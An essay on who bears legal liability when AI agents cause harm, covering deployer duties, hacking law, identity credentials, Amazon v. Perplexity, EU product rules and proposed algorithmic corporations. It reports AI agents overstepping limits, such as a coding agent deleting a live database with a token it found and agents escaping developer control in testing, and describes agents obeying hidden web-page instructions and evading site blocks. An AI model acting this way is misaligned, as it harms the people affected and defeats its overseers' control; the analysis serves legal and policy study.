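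British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's answer. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

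The ruling does not bind other courts, and the facts were simple. The chatbot was on the airline's own site and only gave information, and Moffatt had kept a screenshot of its answer. If two agents had arranged the booking, the airline might have had the only record, leaving the customer with nothing to show the tribunal.

California has since enacted a similar rule. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

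AB 316 removes only the defence that the AI acted by itself. A claimant still has to prove negligence or some other legal wrong, and the defendant can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. For example, if a California landlord's AI agent wrongly tells a tenant to leave and the tenant pays for a hotel, the landlord cannot argue that the agent made the decision by itself. But if the developer had released a faulty update that morning, the landlord can raise that, and the court may then divide the blame.

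### From control to proof

The regulators mostly state their conclusion without arguing for it. The reasoning that best supports it has four steps:

1. The deployer decides whether to use an agent, which accounts and tools it can reach, and how much it may spend.
2. These choices usually allow the deployer to prevent a loss more cheaply than anyone else. The purchasing firm knows how much toner it uses, but the developer and the payment company do not.
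3. The law should place the loss on the party that can prevent it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to act. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this argument about accidents in 1970.
4. The deployer can also record the permissions it grants and the actions that follow. It should therefore keep the proof, and accept the consequences if it has none.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) draws much the same lesson from Ferguson's remarks. Brinsa takes them to mean that those who wrote an agent's instructions, gave it its powers and held the records will have to answer for what it does.

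The point about prevention is convincing for the purchasing firm's failure to limit total spending. The firm could easily have set a cap of $10,000 a day, and no outsider could have chosen the right figure. The point is less convincing for the hidden instructions on the web page, because the developer can test how often its model obeys such text and retrain it, while the firm can do neither. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the main gaps in liability on the developers' side.

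Deployers also grant permissions without meaning to. Brinsa describes an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a problem with a credential. The agent found a token that gave access to PocketOS's cloud storage in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the volume containing the live database.

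PocketOS had not chosen to let the agent delete live data. Someone who holds the deployer responsible would answer that a company controls which files its agent can read and should not leave a powerful token in one of them. This is a fair point, but a small company may not know what each token can do. If its cloud provider offered only tokens with wide powers, the provider could also have prevented the loss by offering narrower ones.

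Existing law less clearly requires whoever controls an agent to keep proof of what it did. In US federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if a party destroyed them, or let them disappear, to keep them from the other side. The rule applies only to records that the party should have kept because it was in a lawsuit or expected one. A firm that left its agent's logging off long before any dispute arose would normally escape this sanction. Existing law may therefore hold the deployer responsible while leaving it free to keep few records. Supporting duties are meant to solve this incentive problem.

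UK data protection law gives deployers a stronger reason to keep proof. An organisation that controls personal data must be able to demonstrate that it follows the main data protection principles. If it breaks the law and someone suffers damage, it must pay compensation unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible. A company whose agent emailed customers' medical details to a stranger would need records to prove this. The rule does not apply to a dispute over an agent's toner purchase, because the dispute is not about anyone's personal data.

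### Hacking law and intent

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised a different difficulty the week after Ferguson spoke, when he testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. According to Zweifel-Keegan, Ohm agreed that agents do not act independently of the people who create them, but said that the civil and criminal laws against hacking are badly suited to making anyone liable for what agents do. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation.

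Suppose the purchasing agent, while looking for the lowest price, guesses a password and opens a supplier's private price list. A human buyer who did this on purpose could be guilty of a crime. But the employee only asked for cheap toner and did not know about the password, and a court cannot convict the agent because it is not a person. A prosecutor could show that the access was unauthorised, but not that any person intended it.

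The gap narrows once people at the firm know what is happening. Under general tort law, someone who knows that a result is almost certain can count as intending it. If the firm's managers had read logs showing that the agent guessed passwords every week, and had left it running, they would find it much harder to call the next intrusion unintended. Good logs could therefore expose the firm to a more serious claim, so a cautious lawyer might advise the firm to read them less often.

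English law has a similar gap. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the basic hacking offence requires a person who intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised.

The objection matters more if governments rely on lawsuits to keep agents safe. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts say US law may not cover agents that go rogue. Members of Congress were drafting bills on the subject by October.

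### What negligence and consumer law can reach

Ohm and Ferguson disagree less than they seem to, because Ohm was discussing hacking statutes and Ferguson was relying on product liability and consumer protection. A negligence claim does not require intent. The supplier would have to show that the purchasing firm owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused its loss. The supplier could point out that the firm let an agent use the web freely, did not restrict it to public pages and never checked what it did. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which the *Los Angeles Times* reported in November, similarly alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

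The supplier would have to bring this claim under state law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some victims to sue, but it expressly rules out suits under the Act for negligent software design.

Many US states do not allow a negligence claim for purely financial loss unless the two sides had a special relationship, such as accountant and client. If the supplier spends $30,000 finding out how someone got into its price list, its loss is purely financial because nobody is hurt and nothing physical is damaged. Courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts as damaged property. Agents that buy, book and send messages will mostly cause financial losses, so this limit could defeat many claims where intent is not an obstacle.

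Consumer law avoids both difficulties where it applies. The FTC can act against a misleading claim without proving that the company meant to mislead, and the CMA can fine a shop whose agent misstates customers' rights. But individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the agency has had more trouble recovering money for victims since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling. These laws also mainly protect consumers, so they would do little for a payment company in a dispute with a business customer.

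That payment company would probably sue the purchasing firm for breach of contract, a claim in which intent and carelessness hardly matter. The firm could deny that the orders were its own, and neither AB 316 nor the regulators' statements would rule out that defense. It would not need to argue that its agent had acted autonomously, which AB 316 would forbid in California.

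## The view that liability needs authority others can verify

If the purchasing firm denies placing the printer orders, the payment company has to work out who sent them. An employee might have typed them, the firm's agent might have placed them, or a thief might have used the firm's password. The firm would probably have to pay in the first two cases and would have a good defence in the third. But the payment company may see the same thing in all three cases, a correct login followed by an order for toner.

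People who design login and permission systems see a gap in the regulators' position. They think a rule that makes the deployer responsible achieves little until outsiders can check whose agent they are dealing with and what it is allowed to do. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) sets out the problem for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used standards for logging in to websites.

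### Where existing logins stop working

Current standards work well when a company's agent uses the company's own systems, because one organisation controls the logins and sets the rules. According to South, the standards start to fail when an agent deals with someone else's systems. Most disputes over liability would also arise from those dealings.

Agents often act as if they were the user, and many services log an agent's requests the same way they log the user's own. Agents that operate a web browser are the hardest to spot because they read the screen and click buttons, bypassing the interfaces where programs normally have to ask for permission. South wants agents to present a credential that names both the user and the agent, which would let the payment company tell the agent's orders from an employee's.

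The credential would also have to reflect what the user agreed to, and South expects requests for consent to multiply. One person could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. If the agents asked about 1,000 of these and each answer took five seconds, the user would spend 83 minutes a day answering. Most people would soon approve without reading, so their consent would be poor evidence of what they wanted. South would rather users set a budget and other limits in advance, with agents asking only about unusual requests.

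Authority is harder to verify when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose the purchasing agent hands a task to another company's price comparison agent, which asks a third agent to reserve stock. The supplier has to verify every step back to the firm and check that nobody added permissions along the way. Cancelling permission is also hard. If the firm withdraws its agent's authority, some credentials further down the chain may keep working, because outsiders can check them without contacting the firm. South suggests credentials that allow only a fixed number of uses. A credential good for two orders would have limited the printer loss to $10,000.

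No popular protocol supports an agent that several people share. If an office manager and an intern both instructed the same agent in a group chat, the supplier would see a single customer, even though only the manager is allowed to buy equipment.

### Capability and authority

Bucci and Lu distinguish capability, which is what a system is technically able to do, from authority, which is the right to do it. A working login shows only that a system has the capability. An employee with the key to the stationery cupboard understands that this is not permission to take everything home. Designers cannot count on software to understand this, so they have to enforce the difference with access controls and checks. Without them, an agent can act up to the limit of its capability, even where it has no authority. At PocketOS, the coding agent was able to delete the live database with a token it had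 found, although nobody had authorized it to do so.

Bucci and Lu want the system that receives a request to check whether the agent's authority covers the requested action, and to refuse if it cannot tell. A shop following this rule would lose a sale each time it turned away a genuine customer. Organisations may also read the same limit differently. Authority to buy "office supplies" might include a printer at one shop and only paper and toner at another.

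Better checks could also make it harder for outsiders to rely on apparent authority. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, a company email address was already not enough to establish it. If shops could verify an agent's authority in a second at almost no cost, a court might decide that a shop that didn't check could not reasonably have believed the agent was authorized.

### Agent identifiers and shared infrastructure

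*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by the AI governance researcher Alan Chan, Kolt and colleagues, proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The paper compares this with identifying a particular Boeing 747. Knowing only the model of an aircraft does not help much after a crash. One AI model may serve millions of people at once, so knowing only the model would not show which instance was involved in an incident.

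An outsider could use the identifier to look up an agent's safety certificates or find out whom to contact if the agent malfunctions. Chan and his co-authors think identifiers are most justified for systems that can have a large effect, for instance by making payments or contacting people. That would include the purchasing agent but probably not an agent that sorts its owner's photographs.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) goes further and covers technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents themselves, comparable to HTTPS, which made online shopping safer. Some of these systems would tie an agent to a legally responsible person or firm. Others would control how agents communicate, or detect and undo harmful actions. A system for reversing transactions might have recovered the printer money if someone had noticed before the supplier moved it.

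Shared infrastructure is of little use until many people adopt it. A supplier has little reason to read agent identifiers if few agents carry them, and developers have little reason to add identifiers that no supplier reads. South also warns that vendors may build incompatible systems, so an agent would need a different identity for each.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over an agent that Amazon did not want in its store. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

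Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to identify the assistant in its "user-agent string", a line of text that names the software making a request, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon also alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

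Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, and won at first. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which users had let a company work through their Facebook accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had told the company to stop. It reasoned by analogy that a bank can turn away a man carrying a shotgun even if he has a friend's key to a safe deposit box there.

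The Ninth Circuit paused Chesney's order before it took effect and overturned it on 4 August. The hacking law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation. "Whoever" means a person or company, and the court considered the assistant a tool. Perplexity's own servers had never contacted Amazon's, so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the store. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make people criminals for using an AI browser.

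The ruling therefore does not establish that a user's permission overrides a website's refusal. According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. The court added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

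Bucci and Lu hold that an automated system can exercise only the authority of someone who has the right to act. That principle favours Amazon, because a customer's right to use an Amazon account comes from a contract with Amazon, and if the contract forbids agents, the customer has no right to send one. Perplexity argued in a blog post, *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025), that an assistant has the same permissions as its user. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Perplexity in court, likewise stresses that users operate the tool. Their argument is persuasive when the assistant works much like a browser, since nobody asks Amazon's permission to use Firefox, but less so when an agent shops while its user is asleep. Ropes & Gray note that the court left room for a different result if an agent is more autonomous or contacts a site directly.

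Treating the user as the one who entered the store is a form of principal-based liability, which users may not welcome. Eric Goldman, the law professor who hosts the blog where McCarthy wrote, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's customers. Contract claims over unwanted access can succeed. The data company hiQ won an important ruling against LinkedIn under the hacking law, but a court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and Ropes & Gray report that hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

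The court also did not decide whether an agent must identify itself. Perplexity's refusal to label its assistant did not make it likely that the company had engaged in hacking, but a contract could still require a label.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026) writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

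The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords. Amazon evidently did not need Muse to identify itself in order to block it. But recognising an agent is not enough for a shop to know which customer sent it or what that customer allowed it to buy.

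### Privacy and anonymous use

The records that let an investigator trace an agent can also let companies follow its user from site to site, as South acknowledges. Suppose an agent uses the same identifier to order a pregnancy test, ask about a flat and contact a divorce lawyer. Anyone who combined the three records would know something the user may not have told her family. In a shop, she could have bought the test with cash without giving her name, so a duty to identify agents might leave her with less privacy.

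South's main reply is selective disclosure, using credentials that reveal only what the other side needs. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, is a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. With one, a pharmacy could learn that an agent has authority to spend $50 without learning whose money it is. Login providers can also give each website a different identifier for the same person, which makes it harder for two shops to match their records. South thinks selective disclosure will be difficult to fit into existing identity standards and regulations.

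Liability limits how anonymous a credential can be, because a claimant eventually needs someone to sue. As a compromise, a bank could issue the credential, keep the user's name and disclose it only under a court order. The pharmacy could then pursue an unpaid bill. But the user would have to trust the bank, and both thieves and governments would want its records.

### Excluding rivals' agents

A shop that can identify an agent can also refuse it because a competitor made it. According to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026), Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements. Amazon reportedly plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well (TechSpot, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, 2026). This is a problem for voluntary identification, because developers have a reason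 to disguise their agents if the ones that identify themselves are the easiest to block.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for a small shop, but Amazon sells far more than one restaurant does, so a customer who cannot use an agent there loses more. South makes a better case for identification. Websites already block bots aggressively to prevent abuse, which also shuts out well-behaved agents, and a reliable way to identify themselves could get those agents in. That should work for a shop that wants the sales but fears fraud, though it offers less to a developer whose agent competes with the shop's own.

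A legislature could separate the two issues by requiring agents to identify themselves and forbidding dominant platforms from refusing an agent merely because a rival made it. Without such a rule, US competition law generally lets a company choose whom it deals with.

### Agents whose operators do not register

A fraudster has no reason to register an agent honestly, and even registration may prove little. South criticises a method used with the Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting AI models to tools, for letting any program register itself and receive credentials without a link to a real developer or organisation.

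Chan, Ezell and colleagues give a partial answer in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), suggesting that companies that supply agents with tools or computing power could make identification a condition of service. A shop could similarly let unidentified agents look at prices but not place orders. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that South describes as promising, would support this by having agents sign their requests to websites. The signature identifies the company whose platform runs the agent, not the user, so the payment company would still need separate proof that the purchasing firm had authorised the toner orders.

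An unregistered agent that operates a browser can still pass for a human customer. To keep such agents out, a shop would have to ask customers to prove they are human, perhaps through a commercial identity check. Even customers who have never used an agent would then lose some privacy. A shop might think the check worthwhile for a $5,000 order from a new account, but it would be hard to justify for a single toner cartridge.

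## The view that the principal alone cannot carry the liability

If the purchasing firm had kept perfect records, the payment company could prove that the firm's agent acted within its authority when it placed all eight printer orders. But the payment company would still lose its money if the firm was bankrupt. Even if the firm paid in full, the developer whose model obeyed the hidden instructions would pay nothing.

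Some legal writers, including Rossini, think the law lets developers escape liability too easily. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposed three changes to make AI companies answer for how their systems behave. Assigning liability is difficult partly because several companies can be involved in a single agent. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customises and deploys the agent, and the user who gives it a task. A rule that holds only the principal liable usually covers just the deploying company and the user.

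### Principals who cannot pay

A judgment is worth no more than the loser can pay. Arbel and colleagues add that a principal may be dead, hard to find or outside the court's jurisdiction. Economists call the lack of money the "judgment-proof problem", and it weakens deterrence as well as compensation. If *W* is the wealth a claimant could actually collect, the earlier formula becomes:

Expected liability = *q* × the smaller of *H* and *W*

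In the printer example, the harm *H* was $40,000 and the control that would have prevented it cost $15,000. If the firm has only $10,000 to lose, its expected liability is $10,000 even when the claimant is certain to prove its case (*q* = 1), so the firm still saves money by not buying the control. Better records cannot change this, because they can only raise *q*.

Individuals and small firms can now run agents that cause far more damage than their owners could pay for, though this problem hardly matters for a bank. Compulsory insurance would help, because damages could be paid from the insurer's money as well as the owner's.

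### Users who cannot judge or control the model

Many of those owners also do not know what risks they are taking. OpenClaw is open-source software for running personal agents. According to Undark (2026), it gives agents broad permissions, and its users often do not understand the security consequences.

An article in Lawfare argues that AI is so opaque and complex that few people besides its developers can find or fix its defects. But the article also defends holding users liable when they know about a danger. For example, a doctor who uses a diagnostic tool despite knowing its error rate should share the blame for a wrong diagnosis. By the same reasoning, a doctor should bear much less of the blame if the supplier concealed the error rate.

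Testing gives a deployer limited protection because the developer can later change the underlying model. Suppose a firm tests its agent carefully in March and finds that it ignores hidden instructions. If the developer replaces the model in April, the March results are little guide to how the agent will behave in May. The firm could repeat its tests after every update, but only if the developer announces them.

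The Belgian law professor Maarten Herbosch thinks such problems are narrower than they look. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), he finds that AI largely fits traditional tort law. He allows exceptions for complex systems and for systems that benefit third parties, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. His view seems right for a florist whose agent quotes the wrong price, since the florist can check prices. However, an agent built on a general-purpose model is a complex system, so the first exception could cover a large share of the agents now in use.

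### Harm from several principals' agents together

Suppose a clinic stores vaccine for a charity and the clinic's refrigerator fails. The clinic's agent asks a repair company's agent for the next available visit. The repair company's agent passes the job to a subcontractor's agent, which books the next visit on its usual route, four days later, and vaccine worth $30,000 spoils. The logs contain every message, every agent has a known principal and no agent exceeded its authority, but the charity still does not know whom to sue.

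*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that systems of several agents create risks that a single agent does not, and that the companies selling agents depend on other companies for the models. In the vaccine case, the three agents might come from three developers, all using the same model.

Srinivasan (2026) thinks California's AB 316 does not settle such cases. It stops each company from blaming its agent's autonomy but does not tell a court how to divide the loss. She suggests three rules for developers whose agents combined without direct human authorisation. The rules give different results if one developer has gone out of business. Suppose a court assigns 50% of the fault to the bankrupt developer of the repair company's agent and 25% to each of the other two developers.

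| Rule | What the charity could collect |
|---|---|
| Proportional fault: each developer pays only its share | $15,000 |
| Joint and several liability: any developer at fault may have to pay everything | $30,000 |
| Presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible, unless it proves otherwise | Little, if the bankrupt developer built that agent |

Joint and several liability protects the charity best, but a solvent developer could have to pay $30,000 for a loss that was mostly someone else's fault. That risk might make developers more careful about which other agents they let their own agents work with, but it might also make them refuse to work with agents from small companies.

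### Agents with no traceable principal

Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer attacked by a coding agent, had nobody to sue. According to Intelligibberish's *The Accountability Gap* (2026), the agent ran on OpenClaw and its creator remained anonymous. A perfect log on the creator's computer would not have helped Shambaugh, because he did not know who the creator was.

Some principals will want to stay hidden. Arbel and colleagues point out that even people with no bad intentions risk liability by running an agent, so they have a reason to make its actions hard to trace to them. They can also hide more easily than a human fraudster can, because starting another copy of a model takes much less effort than stealing an identity.

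The developer or the hosting company may be the only defendant left if nobody can find the principal. Open models weaken this recourse, because their developers publish them for anyone to download and may have no record of who is running them and no way to switch them off.

### The EU's product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will make it easier to sue developers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. If a company builds an agent with another company's model and the model is defective, the injured person can generally sue both companies. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person may be able to sue its importer or authorised representative instead.

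The directive also deals with missing proof:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The manufacturer can try to prove otherwise.

This reverses part of the incentive to keep poor records, because withholding logs strengthens the claimant's case. But the order covers only evidence the developer has, so a developer that never made a log would have nothing to withhold. The claimant would then have to rely on a separate rule, which lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

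The directive has large gaps for agents. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. If a home assistant's agent wiped a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them, but the payment company could not claim for the printer orders, nor PocketOS for its deleted database. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect many volunteers.

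Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The rules will also vary between countries. For example, the directive lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but countries may remove that defence in some circumstances. This could matter greatly for AI, because developers often discover new kinds of misbehaviour only after release.

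A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of the remaining cases. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people who sue for negligence. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. That could have helped claimants sue deployers as well as developers. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) reports renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents. Jahangir also interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left.

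### Lawsuits against developers in the US

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards.

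California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on product liability. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

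A win for Bonta would not show that a developer must answer for an agent that a customer set to work, because OpenAI was both principal and developer. But the case shows that product rules alone may not be enough, since the EU directive covers products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, and these were experimental models in OpenAI's own tests.

Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. But he says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a state attorney general has this much trouble getting a developer's records, a small business that needs them as proof would probably have more.

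Other cases are closer to the usual situation, in which one company builds the AI and another uses it. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a discrimination suit against Workday, which sells software that screens job applicants. A court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday's tool acted as the agent of the employers using it, so Workday could be liable. PYMNTS also reports that Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI for product liability and negligence.

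Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the White House's reliance on liability to lead to conflicts over who pays.

Ramakrishnan (2026) considers liability after the event inadequate by itself for developers of the most advanced models, and "in certain respects perverse". Society relies heavily on those developers to discover the risks of their own models, but a developer that fears lawsuits might investigate less, since its findings could become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs.

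### The A-corp

Sometimes neither the developer nor the user could reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues compare this with a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder for private reasons. A law that could punish only Wal-Mart would miss the person best able to prevent the crime. They want the law to act on AI agents directly, as it does on the employee, by putting at risk the resources the agents need.

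Their proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The purchasing firm might use one as follows:

1. The firm registers an A-corp, names itself as the owner and puts in $20,000. A public registry gives the A-corp a unique number.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key. With it, the manager can spend the A-corp's money and sign contracts in its name.
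3. The manager gives other agents tokens with narrower powers. One may only compare prices, while another may buy goods for up to $5,000.
4. Before paying, the payment company checks the token against the registry and refuses any order outside its limits.
5. If there is a dispute, the payment company sues the A-corp. Investigators can follow the token back to the manager's key and the firm.

The law would treat anything done with a valid key or token as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp could not argue that an agent had exceeded its authority, so the firm could not deny that the eight orders came from its A-corp.

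The firm might still owe less than it does now. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, which means that owners normally lose only what they put in. The payment company could collect $20,000 of its $40,000 from the A-corp, but without the A-corp it could have claimed the full amount from the firm. Courts could make the firm pay the rest if it had given the A-corp too little money for its business, mixed the A-corp's funds with its own or used the A-corp for fraud. Arbel and colleagues would also accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. But unless an A-corp must hold a minimum amount of capital, it makes the principal easier to find without ensuring that anyone can pay.

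The proposal also depends on how agents respond to losing resources. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to guard their keys, supervise other agents and avoid lawsuits. A-corps with careless managers would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change. This is some evidence that agents respond to incentives, but it does not show how they would behave under attack. An agent might follow a criminal's hidden instructions to empty the A-corp's account.

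Setting up A-corps would take legislation and a national registry, and eventually agreements for countries to recognise each other's A-corps. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that software helps to govern. Arbel and colleagues doubt that voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check its registration beforehand, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Agents that take significant actions would therefore have to register, and businesses would have to check that they had. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm.

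Giving AI agents control of companies also carries risks. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that businesses run by algorithms should be banned because they would mostly be useful for crime. An agent could also behave well until it had enough money to do serious damage. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents will seek resources anyway, and that assets are easier to seize legally when an A-corp holds them openly.

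### The case for keeping the deployer first

People who would hold the deployer responsible first can accept that developers are sometimes at fault, but they worry that sharing liability weakens everyone's reason to act. Suppose a $25,000 control would prevent an otherwise certain loss of $40,000. A deployer that expects to bear the whole loss will buy the control. If the law always split the loss equally, the deployer and the developer would each expect to pay $20,000, and neither would buy it alone.

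This objection is strong against fixed shares of liability but weaker against shares that depend on fault. If a court would put most of the loss on whichever company neglected an obvious precaution, each company still has a reason to take the obvious precautions open to it. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Stanford white paper that rejects the idea that an AI's autonomy by itself leaves a gap in responsibility. Courts can examine what the developer, the deployer and the user each did.

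Supporters of the deployer-first rule also rely on contracts. The victim sues one obvious defendant, the deployer, which then recovers the money from the developer if the model was defective. A deployer can negotiate for the right to recover before buying the agent. A large bank can probably secure it, because developers want its business.

Most customers have much less bargaining power. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that companies usually offer software "as is" and disclaim liability in contracts that consumers cannot negotiate. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products in the twentieth century, but software disclaimers survive. Business contracts often cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the purchasing firm paid $200 a month for its agent, it could recover at most $2,400 of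 its $40,000 loss under such a cap.

A liability cap also has less effect on outsiders than on the customer who accepted it. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, warns that contracts between businesses and vendors "do not bind consumers or regulators". The EU directive likewise forbids manufacturers from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person. Even the customer's acceptance may be disputed if an agent accepted the terms. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* treats as unsettled whether a consumer has received notice of terms, or given informed consent to them, when only the consumer's agent saw them.

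## Does a signed delegation token tie an act to its principal?

The payment company first has to connect the printer orders to the purchasing firm, whoever ought to bear the loss. A signed delegation token could do this. To sign one, the signer's software combines the token's text with a private key, a long secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key was used to sign this exact text, because changing a single character makes the check fail.

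### Linking a user, an agent and a grant of authority

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to issue such tokens with two widely used standards. OAuth 2.0 lets people give one service limited access to another without handing over a password, for example so that a calendar can read flight bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the person is. A login provider, such as Google or an employer's login system, checks the person's identity and signs a token that other services can verify.

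The design has three tokens:

- The user's identity token shows who the user is. The login provider signs it, as it would for an ordinary login.
- The agent's identity token shows which agent is making the request. It can also list what the agent is able to do.
- The delegation token gives that agent authority to act for that user. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, so nobody can move the grant to a different agent.

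The agent's identity token can help prevent harm as well as trace it. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's details. The portal gives the agent all of a patient's records, including a video that the agent cannot process. The agent then recommends a diagnosis from the text alone. If its identity token had listed the agent as text-only, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

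South and colleagues acknowledge that users may have to authorise an agent separately at each service, and that the login provider can see which services the agent visits. Verifiable credentials, signed statements that an agent can present without going through a central provider, would give users more privacy. But they would need extra work to match OpenID Connect's established methods for renewing and cancelling tokens.

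### Checking the purchasing agent's token

Suppose the firm's finance director gives the purchasing agent authority for one day. A simplified delegation token might contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The firm's finance director |
| Agent | Purchasing agent 7 |
| Purpose | Buy printer stock |
| Limit | $5,000 per order |
| Expiry | 5 p.m. on 12 January |
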